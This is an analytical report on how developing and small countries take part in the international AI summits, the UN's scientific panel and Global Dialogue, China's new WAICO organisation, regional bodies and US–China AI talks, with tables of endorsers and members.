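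Governments can attend a summit without endorsing its outcome. China took part in the Seoul summit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* (2025), but declined to sign, according to Telecom Live's *For the first time, India invites China to its AI Summit*. Neither article gives a reason. Zimbabwe, which has no frontier developer, may be another example. It sent a deputy minister to New Delhi and is not on the official list of endorsers, but one late endorser has not been publicly named and could be Zimbabwe.

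**Endorsing without acting.** The risk thresholds that governments planned in Seoul never reached the Paris statement, but that was a joint failure, not one government's. There is no well-documented case of a government without a frontier developer breaking a summit promise, probably because the texts contain so few specific ones. The US comes closest to endorsing a text it had no intention of building on. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration even though its delegate, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

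### Too few officials and too many meetings

An African technology ministry could have sent people to the Paris summit in February 2025, an African AI summit in Kigali that April, the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and a UN dialogue in Geneva that July. Each had its own agenda and papers. If only two people at the ministry understand AI, preparing properly for all four would leave them little time to write their own country's AI policy.

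The Pacific islands are the best evidence that small administrations struggle to take part in the summits. Okolo and Raji list 14 Pacific island countries, and only Fiji is on the New Delhi list. They attribute the region's small role in AI governance to isolation, reliance on tourism and poor infrastructure, which lead governments to work on basic digital services first. Even Fiji does not yet have a national AI framework, though it plans to have one by 2027.

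Yet endorsing a declaration takes very little work. Seychelles, Africa's least populous country, endorsed the New Delhi text, while Nigeria, the most populous, is not on the list of endorsers. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on AI in Kigali. Ten months later, only 12 African countries were on the New Delhi list. Kigali was a cheaper trip for most of them, but the meeting was also about African jobs and investment, and came with a proposal for a $60 billion fund. The effects of cost and agenda can't be separated using these figures.

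Podar and colleagues suggest an inexpensive remedy. After each summit, the organisers would ask absent governments to comment on the results and propose subjects for the next one. The institute network could hold similar consultations at meetings of the International Telecommunication Union, which many of these governments attend anyway. The comments would come too late to change the finished text, but they could influence the next host's agenda while it is still open.

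Funding would help more if someone provided it, but Guterres's proposed $3 billion fund is meant for skills, data and affordable computing power, according to UN India's *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address*. It would therefore do more for engineers than for the diplomats who have to read drafts. A shortage of officials explains why many governments contribute little between summits, but it explains less well why they are missing from a list of endorsers.

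### More urgent problems

Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, according to Okolo and Raji. A minister in one of those countries can reasonably put cables and power stations ahead of the danger that an advanced model will deceive its developers. In August 2026, the World Bank said AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly fixed their gaps in power, connectivity and skills (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). That forecast is very optimistic, but it gives a finance ministry a clear reason to fund those three things first.

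Many of the harms that worry these governments also have nothing to do with frontier AI. *Automated inequality*, a commentary in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, cites UN figures showing that 26% of women in Pakistan use the internet, compared with 47% of men. In rural areas, only 7% of women do. A welfare system that relies on digital records will have the least information about the women who need it most, even if its software is simple.

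Governments have acted on these priorities when they set the agenda. The Indian government's summit text, on the website of its embassy in Kathmandu, lists job disruption, bias and rising energy use as the problems needing urgent attention. Wiaterek and colleagues describe the Kigali declaration as optimistic about development and less attentive to systemic risks.

#### Where regional authors disagree

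A week after the Paris summit, five researchers discussed what AI safety means in their regions. The table, drawn from Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), summarises their positions. They spoke for themselves, and two were early in their careers, so the table is not a guide to government policy.

| Speaker | Region | Main concern | What the speaker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
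| Grace Chege | Africa | Foreign companies decide which models to share; little compute, electricity or funding | A substantial African part in safety discussions |
| Craig Ramlal | Caribbean | Dependence on foreign systems; power cuts; threats to jobs in tourism and call centres | A broad definition of safety that each region can adapt; local skills and control of data |
| Maia Levy Daniel | Latin America | Vague and inconsistent bills; systems that companies develop abroad | Clear duties for those companies |
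| Jam Kraprayoon | Southeast Asia | Criminals using frontier AI for cyberattacks and fraud | Tests that use regional expertise; safeguards in local languages; affordable defensive tools |
| Ben Kereopa-Yorke | Oceania | Data centres' use of water and energy; disregard for indigenous knowledge | Community control and consent |

Kereopa-Yorke and Kraprayoon disagree most sharply. Kereopa-Yorke said the AI safety movement had failed because it pursued "undefined futures" while ignoring present damage. Kraprayoon expected frontier AI to cause serious harm soon, and wanted the US, the UK and the EU to do more with Southeast Asia on that risk. Their regions may partly explain the difference. Hundreds of thousands of people already work in large scam centres in Southeast Asia, including in Myanmar and Cambodia, while several Pacific states are losing land to the sea.

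Ramlal's and Levy Daniel's aims are also hard to combine. Ramlal would widen the meaning of safety to include culture, jobs and the environment. Levy Daniel said that Spanish has no perfect translation of "AI safety", and that most Latin American bills don't explain how to carry out the assessments they require. A wider definition could make this vagueness worse. She made an exception for Brazil's bill, which, after three years of discussion, included a detailed method for assessing the effects of algorithms.

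#### When present and future risks overlap

Fraud is the best counterexample to the claim that frontier risks can wait. It already hurts people in Kenya and Cambodia, and better models could make it cheaper to commit by writing persuasive messages, copying voices and running many conversations at once. Testing whether a model will help a scammer in Khmer therefore addresses both a present problem and a frontier risk. Chege's definition of safety includes current risks like this one that could grow as systems improve.

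Low internet use also offers only limited protection. A farmer without a phone can't receive a fraudulent message, but he may still depend on a bank, clinic or electricity grid that attackers can reach. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, told the UN that poorly governed AI could "expose critical systems" and displace workers, without ranking the two risks.

Some of the early summits' agenda, such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, does little for a village without electricity. Work on these risks competes with electrification for the same few officials, but hardly for the same money, because sending someone to a summit costs a tiny fraction of what a power station costs. A poor country can reasonably leave most research on extreme risks to richer ones while insisting on prompt warnings and tests for the frauds it already faces.

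### Does safety spending help development?

Wiaterek and colleagues go further and argue that lasting innovation depends on safety and security, because safety prevents expensive accidents, makes people willing to use a technology, and reassures foreign investors. If they are right, a government would not have to choose between safety and innovation.

The case for preventing accidents is the strongest, although one of the paper's figures can't be right. It gives the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 as 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion. Africa's combined GDP was about $2.7 trillion that year, so $4.12 billion was about 0.15% of it, and 10% would have been $270 billion. The paper's figure for Costa Rica's losses, 2.4% of GDP, is more plausible.

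A rough calculation shows what such a loss would justify spending. Suppose a small country has a one in twenty chance each year of an attack as costly as Costa Rica's, and that better defences would halve the chance. Both numbers are assumptions. The expected saving is

0.5 × 0.05 × 2.4% = 0.06% of GDP a year.

For Barbados, with a GDP of about $7 billion, that is roughly $4 million a year, enough for a small incident response team but not for a laboratory to test frontier models. Such a laboratory would also do less than the team to protect Barbadian servers. The calculation supports spending on ordinary computer security much more than on the specialised work of the AI safety institutes.

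Their nuclear example is harder to interpret. The Philippines spent more than $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never produced power. Wiaterek and colleagues blame a failure to consider local risks, and the plant was near a volcano. But the government that abandoned it in 1986 had just replaced the Marcos dictatorship, whose contract for the plant was notorious for corruption, and the Chernobyl accident had happened that April. The case shows that a country can waste a fortune on a plant that people consider unsafe, but we can't tell from it how much money better planning would have saved.

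The argument that safety work builds the trust needed for adoption relies on the example of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service. The benefits of mobile money are well established. Podar and colleagues cite research finding that it lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, about 2% of the total, out of poverty. But that figure measures the effect of the whole service, so it doesn't show how many customers would have stayed away if security had been weaker. People also kept using M-PESA despite the new frauds and opaque prices it brought. Wiaterek and colleagues themselves say that public trust in AI is already high in the countries they discuss, so a lack of trust can't be holding back adoption there. Safety work might still preserve that trust after an accident.

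They offer no direct evidence on investors. Clear rules can make a country more predictable, but the Australian government dropped plans for mandatory guardrails in 2025 partly because it wanted data centres. Comparing investment in similar countries before and after they adopted AI rules would be a better test.

On this evidence, spending on secure servers, response teams and checks of public systems probably helps a country's development because it prevents losses at home. But much of the benefit of spending on frontier AI safety goes to other countries, so a poor government has a good reason to want someone else to pay for it.

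### The suspicion that safety rules protect the leaders

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, put most clearly the fear that a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion. At the Security Council in September 2026, he warned that pacing must not become gatekeeping. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his argument that the existing gap will widen if a few countries set the pace at the frontier while restrictions hold others back. Dar also called for guardrails and regulation, so his objection was to who would control the rules.

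Pakistan's complaint is older than the recent calls to slow AI down. In May 2024 its diplomats asked for the removal of "undue restrictions" on technology for developing countries, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *At UN, Pakistan urges removal of curbs on transfer of new technologies*. In September 2025 its defence minister said that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. Pakistan could be right that safety rules might block its access to the technology, even if it wants that access for its own benefit and uses whatever argument is current.

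#### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear non-proliferation is the obvious precedent, and Norway's prime minister has proposed an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they are entitled to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

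More than half a century later, Russia and the US still have about 8,100 of the world's 9,745 stockpiled warheads, according to estimates in Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). Critics can therefore argue that the countries that were ahead in 1967 kept their advantage while everyone else accepted inspections. A rule that let today's AI companies keep their models but stopped newcomers from building similar ones would have the same defect.

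Pakistan is an imperfect example of a country held back by nuclear controls, because it never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite other countries' export controls. In November 2026 its ambassador told the Security Council that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. He also asked for developing countries to have a role in creating emerging technologies. Pakistan evidently accepts limits on how states use dangerous technology more easily than limits on which states may have it.

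The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker because AI is useful to almost everyone. A country can manage without a warhead, but losing access to advanced models could affect its hospitals, schools and exporters. Open-weight models are also harder for inspectors to track than nuclear material, because people can copy them in hours. Most of the AI rules under discussion concern testing and reporting, and would leave countries free to use the technology.

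Whether Dar's fear is justified depends largely on whom a rule restrains:

| Possible rule | Who faces the restriction first | Effect on a country without a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before companies release frontier models | The leading developers | Safer imports, perhaps later or at a higher price |
| A slower pace for every frontier developer | The leading developers | More time to catch up |
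| Licences only for existing frontier developers | Newcomers | No chance to compete |
| Export controls on chips and models | Foreign buyers | Loss of access, or dependence on the exporter |

The proposed slowdown in frontier AI development would not harm Pakistan if it applied equally to American and Chinese companies, and would probably narrow Pakistan's gap with them. Dar worries that a slowdown would come with export controls, which is reasonable because the US had restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models only three months earlier. Chege warned in 2025 that leading countries might withhold information about advanced models in the name of national security, and that African countries could suffer for choosing the wrong partners.

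Nuclear policy also suggests a way to answer the suspicion. Wiaterek and colleagues point out that the IAEA includes safety standards in programmes that help countries build skills and infrastructure, so countries receive help along with the restrictions. An AI agreement could similarly combine testing duties with guaranteed access to models and help with using them. The summits have produced voluntary language on both subjects, but no one has offered Pakistan such a deal.

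Staying away from the summits would not help Pakistan get chips. US licensing officials decide on chip exports whether or not Pakistan attends, and the summit declarations contain no export controls that a boycott could block. In New Delhi, another developing country excluded Pakistan. That exclusion may be one reason Dar asked for UN forums open to every state, and Pakistan became a founding member of WAICO.

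### Doubts about voluntary promises

A government may accept that frontier AI is dangerous and still see little point in a summit if the companies and states that matter can ignore its results. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* makes this case most forcefully. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, define intolerable risks and not deploy models that exceeded their thresholds. The essay calls these commitments "empty promises that did not see the light of day" and asks for a binding global agreement.

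That description is overstated, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published safety frameworks, so at least part of the promise has been kept. But each company writes its own framework and can change it later, and a government such as Kenya's has no way to object. This supports the essay's broader point that the history of AI governance shows the limits of relying on voluntary action by companies.

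Governments that act on their own can also face retaliation. Bot Populi links American tariffs on Brazil in 2025 to Brazil's attempts to regulate US social media platforms and to its public payment system, Pix. President Trump also cited the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, so digital policy was not the only cause. Still, a smaller country watching this would have had reason to avoid strict rules for American AI companies unless other countries adopted them too.

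Governments can also stay out of binding agreements, even ones they helped to negotiate. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. Okolo and Raji report that none of the five was among its 16 signatories by July 2025. The convention had been open for signature for only ten months, so slow domestic procedures may be part of the reason. But the five governments had already found the staff to negotiate, so a shortage of officials is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

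These doubts give a government good reason to put little money or effort into the summits, but hardly any reason to refuse an endorsement that requires neither. They fit best with a government that endorses the text, sends a junior minister and keeps its few experts at home. Shortly after the New Delhi summit, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) asked whether the declaration would shape the UN's talks that July or become a ceremonial footnote. A ministry that expected the declaration to have no influence would have had little reason to negotiate over its wording.

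Bot Populi proposes borrowing the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate agreements. Every country would take part, but the most powerful would have the heaviest duties. That would suit Kenya and Barbados, which could accept light duties in return for strict ones on the leading developers, but the US and China would have to agree to the strict ones.

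## The United Nations, China's new organisation and regional bodies as alternatives

Pakistan was not invited to the New Delhi summit, but it has a vote at the United Nations, and in July 2026 it helped found WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation in Shanghai. Most governments that attend the summits also belong to several other bodies that deal with AI. They can take each request to the body most likely to grant it, which political scientists call forum shopping. For example, a government might turn to WAICO to train its engineers, but it has to go to the UN if it wants a formal vote.

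Having an alternative can also help a government at the summit itself. Suppose a host and a guest can make a deal worth 10 in total, for example chips in return for political support. The host could get 2 elsewhere and the guest nothing. If they split the gain evenly, each gets its fallback plus half of what is left, so the guest ends up with

0 + (10 − 2 − 0) / 2 = 4.

If another body then offers the guest something worth 3, the guest's share of the original deal rises to 3 + (10 − 2 − 3) / 2 = 5.5. The numbers are invented, but they show that a guest can gain from an alternative it never uses.

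An alternative gives a government leverage over a summit host only if the host believes the government might choose it, and if choosing it would rule out a deal with the host. Most AI forums don't meet the second condition. Kenya can endorse a declaration in New Delhi and sign a treaty in Shanghai, and the Indian government loses nothing if Kenya does both. Alternatives give more leverage over things a country usually chooses once, such as the supplier of its data centres.

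| Body | Say in decisions | Money | Technical help | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | The host decides, after consulting others | Company deals made alongside | Joint tests, for the institute network's ten members | Low |
| United Nations | One vote per state in the General Assembly | A proposed $3 billion fund with no named donors | A scientific report | Low, though the US objects to a UN role |
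| WAICO | A council takes the decisions | Training places paid for by China | Training, and possibly shared open models | Possible suspicion in Washington |
| Regional bodies and BRICS | Usually by consensus | Little so far | Guides and common strategies | Very low, since members already belong |

A vote is less useful than it seems if the body can't deliver what a government needs. Barbados has the same vote as the US in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly can't license a shipment of chips or order a company to test a model.

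### The UN's scientific panel

In September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in August 2025 as resolution 79/325. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as government representatives. Candidates apply through an open call, the secretary-general proposes 40 of them, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members can have the same nationality or employer, so US and Chinese nationals can hold at most four seats between them, although nearly all frontier developers are based in those two countries.

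Each government participating in the International AI Safety Report can nominate an adviser but has no say over the others. At the UN, Kenya can vote on the whole list, though it has no guaranteed place on it. Nominating an adviser gives a government early access to the evidence, while the UN procedure suits governments that care more about who can claim to speak for science.

In February 2026, a few days before the New Delhi summit, the General Assembly approved the first panel by 117 votes to 2. The US and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

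The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, but the US endorsed the New Delhi declaration the following week. The declaration included no panel or UN dialogue, and the US could have declined to endorse it if it had disliked the wording. In the General Assembly, the US could only vote against a text it disliked and be outvoted.

Paraguay's vote against the panel fits its close relations with Washington, and the country joined the American-led Pax Silica coalition four months later. But Israel, Japan and South Korea already belonged to the coalition and did not vote against the panel. This suggests that needing American chips does not determine how a government votes at the UN.

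### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the AI for Good meeting. The General Assembly had set its themes the year before:

- safe and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in countries' capacity to build and use AI;
- social, economic, cultural and linguistic effects;
- compatibility between different countries' rules;
- human rights, transparency and human oversight;
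- open-source software, open data and open models.

These cover most of what the four summits discussed, including the open models that Chile and Singapore depend on. Every UN member could attend without an invitation, so Pakistan, for instance, did not need to be on good terms with the host.

The resolution provided for a summary by the two co-chairs instead of a negotiated declaration. That spares small delegations weeks of work on drafts, and no government has to refuse anything in public. But a request for compute or training can appear in the summary even if no one has agreed to it. The British chair's summary at Bletchley Park had the same limitation.

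The UN process has one practical advantage over the summits. Its panel reports to the Dialogue, where a government can ask about the evidence and others are expected to discuss it. However, the panel can describe policies but not recommend them, so its scientists can't settle a dispute between, say, Pakistan and the US over access to models.

### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He warned delegates, many from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Early proposals for the organisation included training, research partnerships and shared open-source models.

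President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. By June 2026 the government was stepping up its preparations, according to *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai.

#### The treaty and its aims

Representatives of 29 states signed WAICO's founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair".

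These aims are about as general as those of a summit declaration, but the treaty also creates a permanent organisation. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), it has a council that makes decisions and can admit observers, and a secretariat that carries out the council's decisions. In August its members were still settling its leadership and governance. The influence of Lesotho or Laos will depend on those arrangements and on who pays for the secretariat.

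China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) described WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. That is legally correct, since WAICO is not a UN agency, but the political separation is less clear. According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. He may have believed this, but he also needed China's support for the UN's own work on AI, and refusing to attend would not have stopped WAICO.

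#### Training places

Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, or about 1,000 a year. If China gave them all to the other founding members, each country would get about 27 a year. Each would get fewer than eight a year if China divided the places among some 130 developing countries.

Eight trained officials a year would make a difference to a ministry with two AI specialists, as long as the courses are good and the trainees return. They would matter far less to Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, counts the training places among the conference's landmark outcomes. That is generous, but China had at least made an offer with a number and a deadline, while Guterres's proposed fund still had no named donors by late November.

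Training also has a commercial side, because engineers tend to keep using the tools they learned on. Courses in Shanghai could therefore bring new users to Chinese models and cloud services. The American programme for exporting AI systems has similar aims but is more open about them. For a Zambian ministry, the sponsor's motive matters less than whether its staff can later work with other suppliers' systems.

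#### From 29 members to 38

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a Chinese government release. They were Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Only Brunei and Togo sent ministers. Diplomats already posted to China signed for the other six.

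That made 37 countries. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the higher figure of 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. He did not name the extra country.

The standing committee of China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November, according to the published decision. Guo said China was the first country to ratify it. Most of the 38 signatories had therefore only shown that they intended to join. They will be legally bound only if they ratify the treaty and it comes into force. How many of them follow China in ratifying will be a better measure of commitment than the number of signatures.

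### China's record at the four summits

China has attended all four summits and endorsed the declarations from Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi. It is not on the list of endorsers for Seoul. It sent a vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, to Bletchley Park, and Xi chose a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, as his special representative for Paris. Its delegation hardly took part in the New Delhi summit, though China endorsed the declaration.

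The Chinese government has often announced its own plans shortly before or after other countries' events. Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. Li proposed WAICO three days after the Trump administration published its plan for American dominance in AI. In July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the Shanghai conference, five months after a Chinese vice minister had stayed silent in New Delhi. Chinese New Year partly explains the lower-level presence in New Delhi, but Xi's decision to speak in Shanghai also suggests that he gives priority to the organisation his government created.

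China has reasons to work in both settings. At a summit, it gives up little by endorsing a weak text, and doing so prevents others from presenting it as the country that refused. It can also hear what American companies and officials are promising. In Shanghai, China is the host and pays for much of what is on offer. At the UN, it can rely on support from many developing countries, and more than 140 states co-sponsored its 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building.

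China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's comparison of two "divergent paths": an open, multilateral one led by China and an American one built on export controls and exclusive groups. The contrast has some basis, since the US restricts chips and models. But China also controls exports that other countries need, including rare earths, and its government can restrict its own AI companies.

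China endorsed the New Delhi text five months before the WAICO signing in Shanghai. It could have refused if it had wanted WAICO to replace the summits. Its behaviour so far is consistent with wanting a place in every forum but preferring the one it hosts.

### Who is on more than one list

Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists all the first signatories. The site covers cars and technology, so its list needs checking. Its totals of ten African and twelve Asian countries match those in Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), which is based on a Reuters report. The table sorts the 29 countries by whether they were represented at Bletchley Park and whether they are among the 89 countries publicly named as endorsing the New Delhi declaration.

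| Place on the two summit lists | WAICO's first signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Both Bletchley Park and New Delhi | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya | 4 |
| New Delhi only | Cambodia, Cuba, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Mozambique, Myanmar, Oman, Russia, Senegal, Serbia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 13 |
| Neither | Algeria, Belarus, Cameroon, Congo, Laos, Lesotho, Malaysia, Nicaragua, Pakistan, South Africa, Venezuela, Zambia | 12 |

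Of the 29 WAICO signatories, 17 (59%) had endorsed the New Delhi declaration. These 17 make up 28% of the 60 endorsers outside the US, the UK and the EU. Iran and Tanzania, which joined WAICO two weeks later, had also endorsed it. So more than half of WAICO's known members had endorsed the summit text and were not choosing one forum over the other.

Only four of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park signed in Shanghai: Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya. Much of this difference comes from the British guest list, which included six EU members and several close allies, all unlikely to join a Chinese organisation. Of the four, only Indonesia and Kenya also endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul.

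Six of the eight later signatories are on neither summit list, which brings the number of such countries to 18. WAICO therefore reaches governments that the summits have largely missed, which gives some support to its claim to broaden participation. But its named members include no Pacific island state, and only Cuba and Dominica from the Caribbean. Pacific and Caribbean states, which *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) treats as a distinct type within the Global South, are the countries that both the summits and WAICO reach least.

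CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) described the first signatories as 29 countries of the Global South, but they included Russia, Belarus and Serbia, which don't fit that description. The members' relations with the US range from hostile to close.

#### Kazakhstan and India

Kazakhstan is the only named country in both WAICO and Pax Silica. It joined the American coalition in June 2026 and signed the Chinese treaty in July. In September it backed the Nordic call for control of frontier AI. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the Shanghai conference and said WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI.

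Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia and has minerals that American companies want. It has sought good relations with all three powers for decades, so AI probably did not prompt this behaviour. Its example still shows that, in 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing made a country choose between the two memberships. That could change if the US begins to treat WAICO members as a risk when it licenses chips.

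India, by contrast, stayed out of WAICO. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) called India's position peculiar, because China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Ethiopia had all signed, and India chaired BRICS that year. The Indian government likely had several reasons to decline. It had just hosted a summit as a champion of the Global South and would have been a junior partner in Shanghai. China is also a military rival, and Pakistan was a founding member. India's membership of Pax Silica may have mattered too, though Kazakhstan's case suggests that Pax Silica members could still join WAICO.

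### What regional bodies add

Small states can use regional organisations to agree on a position before they meet larger ones, and to share the work of preparing it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that developing countries share work more generally, by pooling resources and exchanging lessons on using AI through small, specific projects.

**African Union.** The Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in Ghana in July 2024, gives African governments their own account of what can go wrong. Okolo and Raji describe its four types of risk:

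| Type of risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| Environmental | Electronic waste, carbon emissions, data centres' use of water |
| System-level | Bias, discrimination, misuse of personal data |
| Structural | Unemployment, gender inequality, unequal access to AI |
| To African values | Disinformation, harm to democracy, loss of local knowledge and identity |

Only part of this list overlaps with the catastrophic risks discussed at Bletchley Park. The African strategy groups risks by what they affect, whereas the EU's AI Act sorts systems by how serious their risks are. The strategy is therefore more useful for explaining African concerns than for helping regulators decide which systems need testing and where to start.

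The continental strategy is not binding, though Okolo and Raji see it as a basis for a binding agreement later. About 13 African countries had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025, and national laws were moving more slowly. In Nigeria, four merged bills passed their second reading in December 2024. Okolo and Raji note that the main one requires risk assessments but, like the continental strategy, does not grade the risks.

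The 2025 Africa Declaration, adopted in Kigali, proposes a $60 billion fund, which gives African ministers a specific request to take to a summit. Donors have not committed anything near that sum, so the figure is a starting point for negotiation.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI a year later. The guide mainly gives practical advice to organisations that design or use AI, on topics such as human oversight and data handling. Cambodia and Laos can use it without having to write their own, and it makes it easier for companies to follow similar practices across the region.

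The guide doesn't give ASEAN a common foreign policy on AI. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have joined WAICO, while Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica. Thailand and Timor-Leste are not named as members of either. For now, this division lets the region keep contacts with both the US and China. If they pressed for incompatible standards, ASEAN's practice of deciding by consensus could prevent it from responding.

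Ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Santiago in October 2023, about a week before the Bletchley Park summit, and again in Montevideo a year later. UNESCO and the development bank CAF supported the meetings, which produced a declaration on ethical AI and a regional work plan. CAF also helped to pay for the language model Latam-GPT.

These meetings have not produced a common position on larger forums either. Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela were among WAICO's first members, while Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay joined Pax Silica. A Latin American minister at a summit can cite the regional declaration on ethics, but could not credibly threaten to align the region with either group.

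**BRICS** has eleven members, according to the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026): Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It has more economic weight than any regional body. In July 2025 its leaders issued a statement calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and defending each country's right to develop the technology.

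All eleven BRICS members except South Africa endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but only seven have joined WAICO. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have not. The group can therefore agree on principles such as sovereignty more easily than on joining an organisation based in China. The UAE is in Pax Silica and will host a summit in 2028, so it has little reason to give up either for a common BRICS policy.

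### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The US calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November.

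If these talks succeed, they could achieve things that no summit has. The two governments have authority over nearly all frontier developers, so a testing rule that both enforced would cover most of the industry, and they wouldn't have to persuade a hundred other governments to agree to it. For a government that mainly fears a catastrophic accident, an agreement between the US and China would be worth more than another declaration signed by 90 countries.

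Other governments would not take part in the talks, however, and their interests would not always match those of the US and China. An incident channel between the two powers would not have warned Australia about the Medicare breach. They might also agree to keep the most capable models to themselves, which is close to what Pakistan's foreign minister fears. Kenya would still have to seek cheap compute or a test in Swahili outside the talks, because neither power needs the other's consent to provide them.

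In a more hopeful article in Global Times (2026), a researcher at a state institute in Beijing argued that dialogue between the US and China reduces miscalculation and gives other countries a stable setting for cooperation, while bodies such as ASEAN can raise regional problems like AI-enabled fraud. He also warned that regional rules could become closed systems or trade barriers. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the most important decisions to the US and China, and a researcher employed by the Chinese state has little reason to object to that.

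The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for how the wider forums might still matter. In 1967 the US and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons then pressed for changes, and got a stronger right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. The superpowers had to take these demands seriously because the treaty would have been useless without these states' signatures.

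An AI agreement might not depend on other countries in the same way. The US and China could regulate their own frontier developers without Brazil's agreement. They would need wider support mainly to stop companies moving abroad, to control open-weight models, or to learn about incidents in other countries. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, with their large data centres, would probably have more influence over such a deal than Kenya or Barbados.

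### Leverage or exhaustion?

Competition between forums has probably brought small states some benefits. In June 2026 the US and its partners promised wider access to compute, and in July China offered training. But both programmes had been in preparation for months, and no government is known to have used one side's offer to get a better one from the other. The two powers may be competing for partners anyway, in which case a small state such as Laos can benefit without negotiating skilfully.

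If one side changed its offer after a government started talking to the other, that would be clear evidence of leverage. For example, the US could approve chips for Kazakhstan soon after Kazakhstan was offered Chinese ones. Governments and companies rarely publish the details of such talks, so this might happen without outsiders knowing. In June the US gave India an assurance about access to AI models, but India's market and its place in Pax Silica explain that at least as well as the possibility that it would join WAICO.

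For a ministry with few AI officials, the workload depends on how seriously it takes each membership. Some governments needed only an afternoon of an ambassador's time to sign the WAICO treaty. Sending someone to council meetings, answering the UN panel's questions and commenting on a summit draft all take the same few people away from other work. The Global Dialogue and the Shanghai signing both took place in roughly the first half of July, about 9,000 kilometres apart.

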